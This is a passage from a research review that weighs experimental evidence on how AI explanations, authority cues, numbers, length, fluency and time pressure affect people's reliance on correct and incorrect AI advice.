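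Explanations can also make a system look less competent. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed participants an AI that classified images and explained each decision. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. This suggests that people do not treat every explanation as a sign of competence. An empty explanation may damage the system's reputation less than a weak one, because it gives the reader nothing to find fault with.

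### Beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions

Buçinca and colleagues supported the competence-cue account by citing the experiment in Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). It mainly tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the AI was more accurate than people. In that situation, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their results, so Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

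| Task | Items | AI accuracy | People alone, in a pilot | People who later said they mostly ignored the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% | 23% |
| Is a book review on Amazon positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% | 30% |
| Logic questions from the law school entrance test (LSAT) | 20 | 65% | 67% | 11% |

In the baseline condition, an AI called Marvin recommended an answer and displayed its confidence as a percentage. The other conditions added explanations. For the reviews, the simplest version used LIME to highlight the words that supported the recommended answer. A second version highlighted the words that supported each of the two answers. A third, which Bansal and colleagues called adaptive, always highlighted the words for the recommended answer and added the words against it only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. In a fourth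 version, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand.

No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers supplied them. For right answers, they shortened the explanations in a test preparation book to at most two sentences. For every wrong answer, they wrote an argument in the same style to make that answer sound logical, and participants who received wrong advice with an explanation read that argument.

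About 100 people took part in each condition of each task. After every item they found out whether their answer was right, and they earned more for right answers. On the reviews, they got an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, the baseline group, who saw only the AI's confidence, averaged 89%, and people who also saw highlights for the recommended answer averaged 88% (p = 0.24). But when the AI was right, people who saw an explanation for its answer got more items right than the baseline group, which means they accepted more of its advice. When it was wrong, they did worse than the baseline group on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions.

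On the beer reviews, lower accuracy when the AI is wrong means more overreliance, because there are only two possible answers. The LSAT result is a little harder to interpret because someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong answer, so accuracy could fall without people following the AI more often.

On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations regardless of whether they were right, but this was true of only two of the three tasks. They presented the split between right and wrong advice mostly in charts, without significance tests, so that split is also less certain than the comparison of overall accuracy.

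They suggest that people learned to distrust the AI on book reviews because its mistakes there were easy to see. Most people working alone correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong. One participant reported following Marvin's advice for a few rounds, then giving up after two wrong answers. If they are right, a few visible errors can outweigh any improvement an explanation makes to how people see a system. Many real users get no feedback on whether the AI was right, or get it much later.

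Bansal and colleagues did not test an empty explanation, which would have separated the effect of having highlights from the effect of their content. Some of their results still suggest that the content matters. When the AI was less confident, people in the adaptive condition agreed with it less often than people who saw only the evidence for its answer. Both groups saw an explanation, but its content differed.

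The hand-picked phrases gave a more ambiguous result. People rated them as more useful than the AI's own highlights (53% found them useful against 38% for the AI's highlights on the beer reviews, and 50% against 40% on the book reviews), but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The competence-cue account predicts that quality doesn't matter to people who are not thinking hard. This result doesn't establish that, because overall accuracy can stay the same when acceptance changes, as in the invented hotel-review example.

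Participants' descriptions suggest that highlights could also raise acceptance by helping people skim. Among those who said they had used the explanations, 27% on the beer reviews and 32% on the book reviews had used them to read faster. Someone who skims from one highlighted phrase to the next sees mainly the evidence for the AI's answer, and may agree because of that evidence. This would be low-effort reading, but it does not require any belief about the AI's competence. Other participants examined the reasons. One wrote that "Marvin focuses on the wrong points at times" and became more cautious as a result.

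A 2026 study of how people screen innovations is consistent with the beer and LSAT results, this time for prose explanations. According to iStart's trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers found that narrative explanations can suppress "productive overrides", in which people recognise and reject a flawed recommendation. The explanations may have made the recommendations feel more authoritative and complete. A convincing argument could have this effect as easily as a mere sign of competence.

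### Does belief in the AI's competence carry the effect?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured the belief the competence-cue account depends on. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with a SHAP explanation of how much the car's characteristics had contributed to it. The other 98 saw only the recommendation.

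The underlying model was right 98% of the time. That left too few errors to study, so Matschak and colleagues altered some of its input data until it was wrong on half the cars. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. They rated the task's difficulty at 5.78 out of 7.

The main outcome in Matschak and colleagues' study was the number of times a participant gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice, the stricter kind of overreliance. Participants did this about once on average, and 53% never did. The study also counted how often participants corrected a wrong answer by following right advice, which happened 0.6 times on average.

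After the last car, participants answered questions about how clearly they felt they could see the way the AI reached its recommendations (perceived transparency), how good they thought it was at estimating car prices (competence-based trust), and how much of the responsibility for the outcome they assigned to it. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a model in which explanations affect perceived transparency, transparency affects trust and responsibility, and all three beliefs affect behaviour.

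| From | To | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing explanations | Perceived transparency | 0.192 |
| Perceived transparency | Trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 |
| Perceived transparency | Responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | Adopting wrong advice | 0.265 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | Adopting wrong advice | 0.327 |
| Perceived transparency | Adopting wrong advice, directly | −0.255 |

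All six paths are statistically significant. Multiplying the paths splits the link between transparency and wrong advice into three parts:

- through trust: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
- through responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217
- directly: −0.255

The three add up to 0.173. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people resist wrong advice but also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and that these side effects outweigh the benefit.

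This evidence for the competence-cue account is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the beliefs. The large coefficients in the model, such as 0.796, connect one questionnaire answer with another. The only path that starts from the explanations has a coefficient of 0.192.

Multiplying that path by the total of 0.173 gives 0.033 as the effect of explanations on accepting wrong advice through all three beliefs. If the paths are in standard deviations, as their sizes suggest, this effect led people who saw explanations to give up about 0.09 more right answers each, or one more for every eleven people.

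The simple correlations are even weaker evidence, at only 0.097 between seeing explanations and trust in the AI's competence, and 0.105 between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice. Neither is statistically significant, since a correlation has to reach about 0.14 in a sample of 200. On average, people who saw explanations trusted the AI about 0.3 points more on the seven-point scale and gave up about 0.3 more right answers, and chance could easily produce both differences. The effects may still be real, since it would take about 700 people to detect a correlation of 0.105 reliably. But the experiment doesn't establish that explanations raised either trust or overreliance, the two effects that the rest of the chain is supposed to connect.

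Another difficulty is that participants rated the AI after they had made all twelve decisions, so their trust could be a result of following its advice. Matschak and colleagues compared their model with some alternatives, but these concerned how trust and responsibility might affect each other, and none tested whether behaviour affects belief.

The direct path from perceived transparency to adopting wrong advice is negative only when the model controls for how much people trust the AI and how responsible they hold it. Without those controls, the correlation is weakly positive (0.139). Because people who found the AI transparent also tended to trust it (the correlation is 0.774), few participants were high on one and low on the other, and the estimate depends heavily on those few. The apparent benefit of transparency comes from this statistical adjustment, and nobody observed explanations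 making people more resistant to wrong advice.

Matschak and colleagues also report that the two beliefs increased the adoption of wrong advice without significantly increasing the adoption of right advice, which they call a paradox. Yet the total effect of perceived transparency was almost identical for right advice (0.174) and wrong advice (0.173). If these correlations show anything, they fit the competence-cue account's prediction that acceptance rises about equally whether the advice is right or wrong.

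The path through responsibility is slightly larger than the path through trust. A user might follow an AI without thinking highly of it, because the AI seems to be making the decision and would take the blame for a mistake. In the ELM, being solely responsible for a decision is one motive for thinking carefully about it, so an explanation that makes the AI look like the decision-maker could weaken the user's motive to check anything, including the explanation. The evidence that explanations caused users to see the AI as responsible is also weak, as the correlation between the two was 0.100.

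### An explanation does more for an unreliable speaker

Research on human speakers provides better evidence that explaining a claim changes what people think of whoever explains it. In Tešić and Hahn's *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (2023), participants read short dialogues in which one person made a claim, such as that quarantines ended the Black Death. In half the cases, the speaker also explained how. Participants then rated their confidence in the claim and the speaker's reliability, both from 0 to 100%.

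In an experiment with 52 people, explanations raised confidence in the claims from 51% to 62% and the speaker's perceived reliability from 45% to 58%. Statistically, the reliability ratings accounted for about 90% of the effect on confidence. This analysis has some of the same weaknesses as the one on car prices, since the same people gave both ratings, one straight after the other, and might have repeated their first answer. To address this, Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 121 new people, who each gave only one kind of rating. Explanations still raised perceived reliability, from 53% to 63%, among the people who rated only reliability.

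In their largest experiment, with 959 people, they also varied the speaker's expertise. For instance, the person describing how vaccines work was either an immunologist or a subway operator.

| Speaker | Confidence without an explanation | Confidence with an explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% | 5.2 points |
| Non-expert | 49.0% | 60.25% | 11.25 points |

The explanation raised confidence about twice as much when the speaker was a non-expert as when the speaker was an expert, a significant difference (p = 0.003). The experts' ratings had less room to rise, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, the explanation multiplied the odds of the claim by 1.58 for non-experts and 1.27 for experts.

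The result fits the idea that explanations signal competence. People already expect an immunologist to understand vaccines, so an explanation tells them little about the speaker, but a subway operator who explains the immune system well shows knowledge they didn't expect. A non-expert with an explanation was almost as convincing as an expert without one. If explanations work the same way for AI, they would raise acceptance most for the systems that users have most reason to doubt.

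But competence is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If explanations worked only by showing how reliable a speaker was, they should have had less effect once people knew the speaker's background. Yet for the non-experts, confidence rose by 11.25 points, almost the same as the 11.1 points in Tešić and Hahn's first experiment, where participants knew nothing about the source. The explanations may have persuaded people directly, by describing a plausible mechanism.

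Prior knowledge also skewed the ratings. When participants rated only the speaker, adding an explanation to the claim about vaccines slightly lowered the speaker's average reliability rating. Many participants who saw the claim without an explanation already believed it, and they rated the speaker highly for agreeing with them.

Tešić and Hahn tested only good explanations, which people in earlier research had rated between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7, and they point out that poor ones might reduce confidence. Their experiments show that an explanation can make a speaker seem more competent, but not that it would do so regardless of its content.

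### Experiments in which explanations did not raise acceptance

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing explanations that have nothing to do with the advice. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last in the contest. They read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of the song and made a choice. They then saw the predictions of an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers.

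There was no such AI, and the researchers generated the predictions so that half were right and a little under half contradicted the participant's choices. For 40 participants they added what they call bogus explanations. They picked a random line from the lyrics and had ChatGPT write a paragraph on why that line pointed to a winner or a loser.

Seven of the 40 people who saw these explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none, a difference that chance could easily explain. On average, both groups followed the AI in only 8% of the cases where it contradicted them. When switching would have been a mistake, people switched 7% of the time with explanations and 9% without. The group with explanations also thought the AI was less likely to predict the next winner.

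Yet the people who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI. Their median score was −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the others. Only 31 of the 80 people answered these questions, so the gap may not be real. If it is, this is another case where reported trust did not match behaviour.

The experiment is weak evidence against a presence effect. By chance, the people who later saw explanations had done better on their own (70% right against 63%) and had taken longer to choose, so they had less reason to defer to advice. Both groups may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had already committed to. So few people switched that a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

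The bogus explanations also gave specific reasons. Several of the 23 participants who commented on them had considered whether those reasons were good enough, so they were judging the content. Five found the explanations plausible but believed that the AI lacked the information to make such a prediction. One noticed that the explanations contradicted each other. None of them noticed that some paragraphs praised things the AI was not supposed to have heard, like the singer's delivery, although this was the clearest sign that the explanations were invented.

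A much larger set of null results comes from personnel selection. In five experiments published in 2024, 1,403 students and human resources employees acted as recruiters for a car industry company and decided whether 16 applicants met its criteria. A quarter of the advice they received was wrong. The first two experiments compared human advice with AI advice. The other three, with 791 participants, compared AI advice with and without explanations.

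Two of the three experiments used coloured highlights in the résumés to show which words had influenced the AI's advice, once with a limit of 60 seconds per résumé and once with no limit. The third used bars to show how far the applicant met each criterion. The researchers tested whether explanations made decisions better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong, as they should if explanations make people accept more advice of every kind. This interaction was not significant in any of the three experiments. People often followed wrong advice, but to much the same extent with and without an explanation.

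Participants who saw the bars did give right advice higher ratings for usefulness and trust, but they didn't rate wrong advice any higher. If they had taken the bars as a general sign of competence, they should have rated both more highly, so they seem to have compared the bars with the recommendation. A row of green bars beside the verdict "not suitable" is an obvious mismatch, and the researchers chose the format partly because it makes such errors easy to see. Many other explanations make errors harder to catch.

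Each participant in these experiments saw only about four pieces of wrong advice, so the researchers could have missed a small rise in overreliance. Even a clear rise would not have revealed its cause, because no group saw an empty explanation. The studies by Bansal, Matschak, Spillner and their colleagues also lacked such a group. Eiband and colleagues included one, but they measured trust among 30 people.

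## Do authority, numbers, length and easy reading do the work?

An explanation can sound as if an expert wrote it, contain numbers, run to several paragraphs or read smoothly. Psychologists have linked each of these features to its own rule of thumb, and any of these rules could lead a reader to accept wrong advice without using the broader explainability heuristic, by which people associate explainability with capability. If numbers or length were to blame, designers could change those and keep the explanation.

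### Authority

The expertise heuristic is the rule that experts' statements can be trusted. A doctor's title, for example, can make medical information more believable to people who haven't weighed the information itself. If people use the rule as a shortcut, it should save them time and lead them to ignore everything else once they have spotted the expert.

*How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media* (Meinert and Krämer, 2022) tested both predictions with 185 people, most of them students. Participants imagined scrolling through Facebook and chose between two sources of information 48 times. They saw only a plus or minus sign for each source's expertise, ratings by other users, picture and length, not actual posts. When only one source had a plus for expertise, participants took 4.7 seconds on average to choose, compared with 7.1 seconds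 when the two sources matched on expertise. They also felt slightly more certain of their choice. They favoured the expert source, but how strongly is unclear, because the paper's text gives 46% and its table of individual choices adds up to 79%.

The second prediction failed because the other signs still affected how long people took to choose and how certain they felt. Expertise did speed up the choice, but this could also be because it is harder to choose between two sources that match on the attribute people care about most.

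*Humans in XAI* tested whether people follow an AI's advice more when it sounds authoritative. In this 2024 experiment, 742 people chose between lotteries that differed in risk. An on-screen character, Floka, then recommended a level of risk based on a questionnaire they had filled in, and they chose again. One group saw an authoritarian line instead of a reason: "Another decision is inappropriate!" Another group read that their current emotions might be distorting their sense of risk. Two groups received factual explanations, which listed either every questionnaire answer behind the advice (transparent) or three selected points (guided). The control group learned only that the advice came from their personality profile.

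| Explanation | People who followed the advice at least partly |
|---|---|
| Guided | 61.5% |
| Emotional | 60.6% |
| Transparent | 58.1% |
| Authoritarian | 57.9% |
| None | 50.7% |

In simple comparisons, no group differed from the control group at the usual 5% level. After adjustment for people's first choices, age, education and other factors, the guided explanation made people about 11 percentage points more likely to follow the advice, and the other three made no significant difference. The authoritarian line did no better than the emotional one.

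The four explanations are very different, but the groups that saw them followed the advice at rates within four percentage points of each other, all at least seven points above the control group. A presence effect would produce this pattern. Together, the four groups followed the advice 59.5% of the time, but the difference from the control group could still plausibly be due to chance (p is about 0.06).

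Floka's authoritarian line was an order, not a claim to expertise. In a 2020 experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, described in *Humans in XAI*, a robot gave directions in a simulated emergency. People followed it more often when it mentioned its expertise than when it gave no explanation. The lottery experiment also cannot measure overreliance, because the advice was meant to suit each person's taste for risk and there was no wrong answer to accept.

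Wording can suggest expertise even when nobody claims it. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults advice on financial decisions. They wrote three versions of each piece, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, with the same main facts, figures and recommendation. Some participants saw a correct source label, others saw a false one and others saw none.

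Participants rated the source 0.14 standard deviations more knowledgeable when the advice was in the planner's style than when it was in the AI style. They also rated the message as clearer, better reasoned and more relevant, by 0.33. An expert label raised perceived knowledge by 0.23 compared with no label, and its effect did not depend significantly on the style. When participants who saw no labels ranked the three styles side by side, 48% put the planner's first and 21% put the AI's first. Only 7% of all participants said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

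An AI explanation in measured, professional prose may therefore work as an authority cue. But the experiment doesn't show that a professional tone makes people accept wrong advice, because participants only said how comfortable they would be following the advice in someone else's situation, and the researchers had checked the AI-style advice for accuracy.

### Numbers

People may also take figures as a sign of precision and careful calculation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people who had no AI training. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but commented on them differently:

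- One gave a reason in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One announced its action, for example "I will stand still."
- One displayed a list of unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, a learning algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move is.

Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and their confidence in each robot's ability to do its task. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent (p = 0.011). The people without AI training preferred the announcements on every quality except intelligence, on which they showed no preference among the three robots.

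Students trained in AI and people without that training trusted the numbers for different reasons. The students took the figures as evidence that an algorithm was at work and thought they could use them to find faults later, even if they could not interpret them yet. Some of the people without training were impressed because they couldn't understand the figures, and one spoke of their "cryptic incomprehensibility". Training in AI did not remove the heuristic, and may have given the students another reason to use it.

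A few students worked out from the displayed numbers that the robot always chose the move with the highest value. But the values did not show why one move was better than another.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that giving reasons acts as a general cue to competence. People without AI training had no more confidence in the robot that gave reasons than in the one that only announced its moves (p = 0.36), and they did not think it more intelligent. The students rated the robot that gave reasons higher on both measures. If giving a reason automatically signalled competence to people who know little about AI, the untrained group should have shown the effect too.

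Ehsan and colleagues asked participants to rank the robots, which forced them to put one above another even if they thought the two were almost equal. Participants never had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, so the experiment shows that numbers can make people think better of an AI, but not that they increase overreliance.

### Length

Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments in a 1984 study. Students with little at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when all the arguments were weak. Students with more at stake agreed more when the extra arguments were strong and less when they were weak. The students with little at stake seem to have used a rule of thumb that longer messages are stronger.

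*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect with language models. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, drawn from school and professional subjects, and others were trivia. The researchers expected most participants to know too little to answer the multiple-choice questions unaided.

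In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In the second, with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

This looks like the 1984 result, but a longer explanation usually adds content, such as further reasons or detail, that could make it more convincing to a person who reads all of it. To isolate length, researchers would have to add text that gives no further reason, such as a restatement of the answer. They would also have to vary how motivated the readers are, because only unmotivated readers should respond to length alone.

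The participants also responded to at least some of what the explanations said. Their confidence depended on whether the text began with words of certainty or doubt. When the researchers matched this wording to the model's calculated confidence, participants' confidence estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured confidence in an answer, not whether participants adopted it.

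Length does not always count in a message's favour. In the Facebook experiment, Meinert and Krämer found that participants chose sources for their length less often than for any of the other three attributes. Someone scrolling through a feed may see a long post mainly as more work.

### Ease of reading

Processing fluency affects judgement differently, through a feeling of ease. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easy to take in and often true, so people treat ease as a sign of truth even when it comes from something else, here the colour.

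The experiment is persuasive because the colour of the print is not evidence about Chile. A comparable test of AI would show the same advice with the same explanation in two versions, one easier to read than the other. The versions could differ in their print, or in whether they give the same reasons in plain or convoluted language.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested fluent AI falsehoods but did not compare them with clumsy ones. Its 81 participants did not reliably distinguish the fluent falsehoods from the truth, giving the falsehoods an average rating of 6.28 and the truth 5.78 (p = 0.43). They might have done no better with clumsy falsehoods, so the result does not show that fluency misled them.

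However, Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran an experiment comparing highlighted explanations with written ones, which they expected to be harder to take in. People overrelied on the AI more often with the written explanations, on both medium and hard tasks. If people simply took ease as a sign of truth, they should have overrelied more with the highlights.

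This is probably because an explanation that is easy to read is also easier to check. In ELM terms, readability acts as a cue, but it also makes people more able to think about a message. It should help people reject advice when the reasons contain a visible mistake, but it could make them more likely to accept a wrong answer when they can't find a fault in the reasons. An experiment that used only one kind of wrong explanation could find either effect, depending on which kind it used. The highlights also differed from the written text in ways besides readability, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

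Difficult text can persuade people too. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that messages from AI were longer than messages from people with an incentive to persuade, and had more complex sentences and harder words, yet were more persuasive. The paper suggests that sophisticated language may signal expertise, but its analysis indicates that complexity doesn't fully explain the advantage. For Claude, the analysis linked part of the advantage to words of total conviction, such as "absolutely" and "definitely".

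### Neutral and persuasive narratives

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be while keeping length and reading level roughly constant. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person. Half judged whether a secondary school student would pass a class, and the others whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time.

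A quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone. The rest also read a narrative explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write neutrally, persuasively, or in the style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". One extreme example called a student "destined to pass" and any doubt a "baseless attack" on the student's potential. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

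The researchers predicted that stronger persuasion would lower accuracy and raise reliance, the share of decisions that matched the AI's prediction. Instead, only the neutral narratives raised reliance significantly compared with predictions alone (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive narratives was borderline (p < 0.09), and reliance seemed to taper off with the extreme ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

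In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Among those who read narratives, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more.

As in the invented hotel-review example, reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the correct decisions gained by following more right predictions equal those lost by following more wrong ones when

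0.7 × (rise on right predictions) = 0.3 × (rise on wrong predictions).

If reliance rose by 3 points on right predictions and 7 points on wrong ones, accuracy would stay the same and overall reliance would rise by 4.2 points. The real figures may differ, because the experiment could have missed a small change in accuracy and the researchers report no significance test for the split between right and wrong predictions.

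Responses were slowest with the extreme narratives, and response times also varied widely. This is some evidence against a quick shortcut, because people who accept advice as soon as they see it comes with a reason should not need longer to decide. However, the extreme narratives were not the ones that significantly raised reliance. People may have hesitated over them because the language was strange, while readers of the neutral ones used a shortcut.

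The timing method adds to the uncertainty. The narratives appeared word by word, and the clock started once the last word was on the screen. With a quarter of the words delayed by 250 milliseconds and the rest not delayed, the text appeared at about 16 words a second, four times an ordinary reading speed. Many people who read the whole text must still have been reading when the clock started. A slow response could therefore reflect careful thought or just the time needed to finish reading an odd paragraph.

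In Kim and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT's answers, people who saw explanations were less likely to ask a follow-up question. This behaviour fits a shortcut better, because they may have taken the explanation as a reason to stop checking. But they might also have read it and found that it answered what they wanted to know.

If the mere presence of a narrative drives reliance, all three kinds should raise it by about the same amount. Marusich and colleagues report no significant difference in reliance between the three kinds, which is compatible with a presence effect. Reliance did appear to drop for the extreme narratives, which suggests that readers noticed the wording and discounted it. Testing an empty explanation would have given a clearer answer, but the study did not include one.

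In other work on wording, style is hard to separate from substance. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge 40 factual claims, with optional advice in one of eight rhetorical styles. Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning were associated with the largest gains in accuracy. Participants most liked a style that directed them to plausible but tangential context. However, the styles also differed in the information they included, and each was used for a different set of five claims, so some of the differences between styles may be due to the claims.

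### Telling the cues apart

Ordinary AI answers combine most of these features. A neutral narrative in Marusich and colleagues' experiment might have six numbered points, give a person's capital gains to three decimal places and be written in a consultant's tone. If such a narrative made people rely more on the AI, the cause could be any of these features or the reasons themselves.

Outside the laboratory, too, people seem to rarely get AI advice without some kind of reason attached. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five language models and used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the persuasive techniques. Nearly every AI reply contained at least one technique, and 69% contained an appeal to logic, compared with 23% of human replies to the same questions on Reddit. The paper counts ordinary reasoning as persuasion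 and did not measure the techniques' effect on readers.

Researchers can still separate the cues by changing one feature at a time while keeping the reasons the same. The cues should also affect different beliefs.

| Possible cue | What to change | What readers should come to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The named source, or how professional the wording sounds | The source knows the subject |
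| Numbers | Whether the same quantities appear as figures or words | The system calculates precisely |
| Length | Repetition that adds no reasons | There is a lot of support for the advice |
| Easy reading | The clarity of the print or sentences | The statement is true |
| Presence of an explanation | An empty explanation or a neutral text of equal length | The AI is competent |

Fluency should be the easiest to distinguish from a general belief that the AI is competent. If a statement feels true because it is easy to read, people could accept it without thinking better of the system that produced it. Authority and numbers are much harder to separate from competence, because people who believe a source is expert or precise already believe something about its competence. These narrower rules may be part of how an explanation signals competence, rather than alternatives to the competence-cue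 account.

Fluent language can also persuade people by making its source seem competent. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), which examined AI advice for people with type 2 diabetes, describes a "fluency illusion" in which patients infer authority from good language and then act on the advice. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not test it by varying the language. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) likewise cites work in which articulate systems seemed more competent. On this view, people who read a smooth explanation also use the expertise heuristic, but they infer expertise from the quality of the prose instead of a professional title.

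The experiment on financial advice comes closest to the separation in the table. Kapadia and colleagues found that the expert label and the planner's wording both made the source seem more knowledgeable, but the wording was more closely tied to people's opinion of the message, and the label to their opinion of the source. The two cues had largely independent effects.

Researchers could compare a one-sentence empty explanation, with no figures and no named expert, with a long, polished explanation full of numbers. If both raised acceptance of wrong advice equally, the extra features would have added nothing. If only the long one did, researchers would have to remove the numbers, the length and the professional tone one by one, and finally replace the reasons with bad ones, to see which mattered.

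## Do time pressure and mental load make people lean on explanations more?

Both persuasion theories predict that people rely on cues when they are too rushed or distracted to think a message through. If an explanation works as a cue that the AI is competent, adding one should increase acceptance of the AI's advice most among people who are rushed or distracted.

In the classic experiment on distraction, *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976), students listened to a recorded message about tuition fees while noting where on a screen an X flashed up. The Xs appeared more often for some students than for others. Some students heard weak arguments, which were easy to rebut, and others heard strong ones, which were hard to rebut. More distraction made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong ones less persuasive.

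Distraction seems to interrupt whatever people would otherwise have been thinking. Without it, listeners would have objected to the weak arguments and thought favourably about the strong ones. A rival explanation at the time was that people who work hard to follow a message justify the effort by agreeing with it. If so, distraction should have increased agreement with the strong arguments too.

This shows that distraction weakens the effect of a message's content, but for the competence-cue account to hold, distraction must also strengthen the effect of cues. Later persuasion experiments supported this for one kind of cue. Distracted people relied more on how they happened to feel when they formed an attitude, and extra time to think reduced this reliance.

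People in a hurry may accept more AI advice just because copying an answer is quicker than working one out. A test of the competence-cue account therefore needs a comparison group that gets the advice without an explanation.

### Treating aliens against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people prescribe medicine to a series of sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own two-step rules for choosing a medicine. For example, one alien's brain fog meant it had low blood pressure, and low blood pressure combined with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers.

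An AI recommended a medicine and named the intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. Its recommendation was the best medicine in 60% of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw the advice before they answered, while others answered first and could change their answer after seeing it. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one of which counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. Participants could take longer, but the numbers turned red.

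In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. When advice came first, people chose the inferior or wrong medicine the AI recommended 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.13). People who had already worked with timers kept up the pace after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

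The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none at all.

| Measure | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Overreliance, advice after one's own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Accuracy, advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy, no AI | 66% | 51% |
| Time per alien, advice first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |

The timers clearly raised overreliance when people saw the advice first (p = 0.008). They raised it less when people answered before seeing the advice. The two increases differ by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8.5 points, which is weak evidence that the order matters.

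Timers did not raise overreliance in every group. Among participants who received a random mix of no advice, advice first and advice afterwards, overreliance was 50% without timers and 44% with them.

Relying more on the AI was partly sensible. People working alone under time pressure scored 51%, while the AI scored 70% on the same measure, which gave half marks for an inferior medicine. Time pressure reduced accuracy by only 3 percentage points for people who saw the AI's advice first, compared with 15 points for people without an AI.

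The experiment cannot show what the explanations contributed, because every recommendation came with one. Suppose people who saw recommendations without explanations would have overrelied 35% of the time without timers and 53% with them. Explanations would then have added 6 points in both conditions, regardless of time pressure. If those rates had instead been 38% and 45%, explanations would have added 3 points without timers and 14 with them, and this larger effect under time pressure is what the competence-cue account predicts. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether recommendations without explanations would produce similar results.

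Time pressure may make people rely on AI through anchoring rather than persuasion. In anchoring, people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it with effort. Someone in a hurry stops adjusting sooner and ends up closer to the AI's answer. This can happen even if the AI gives no explanation and the person doesn't believe it is competent.

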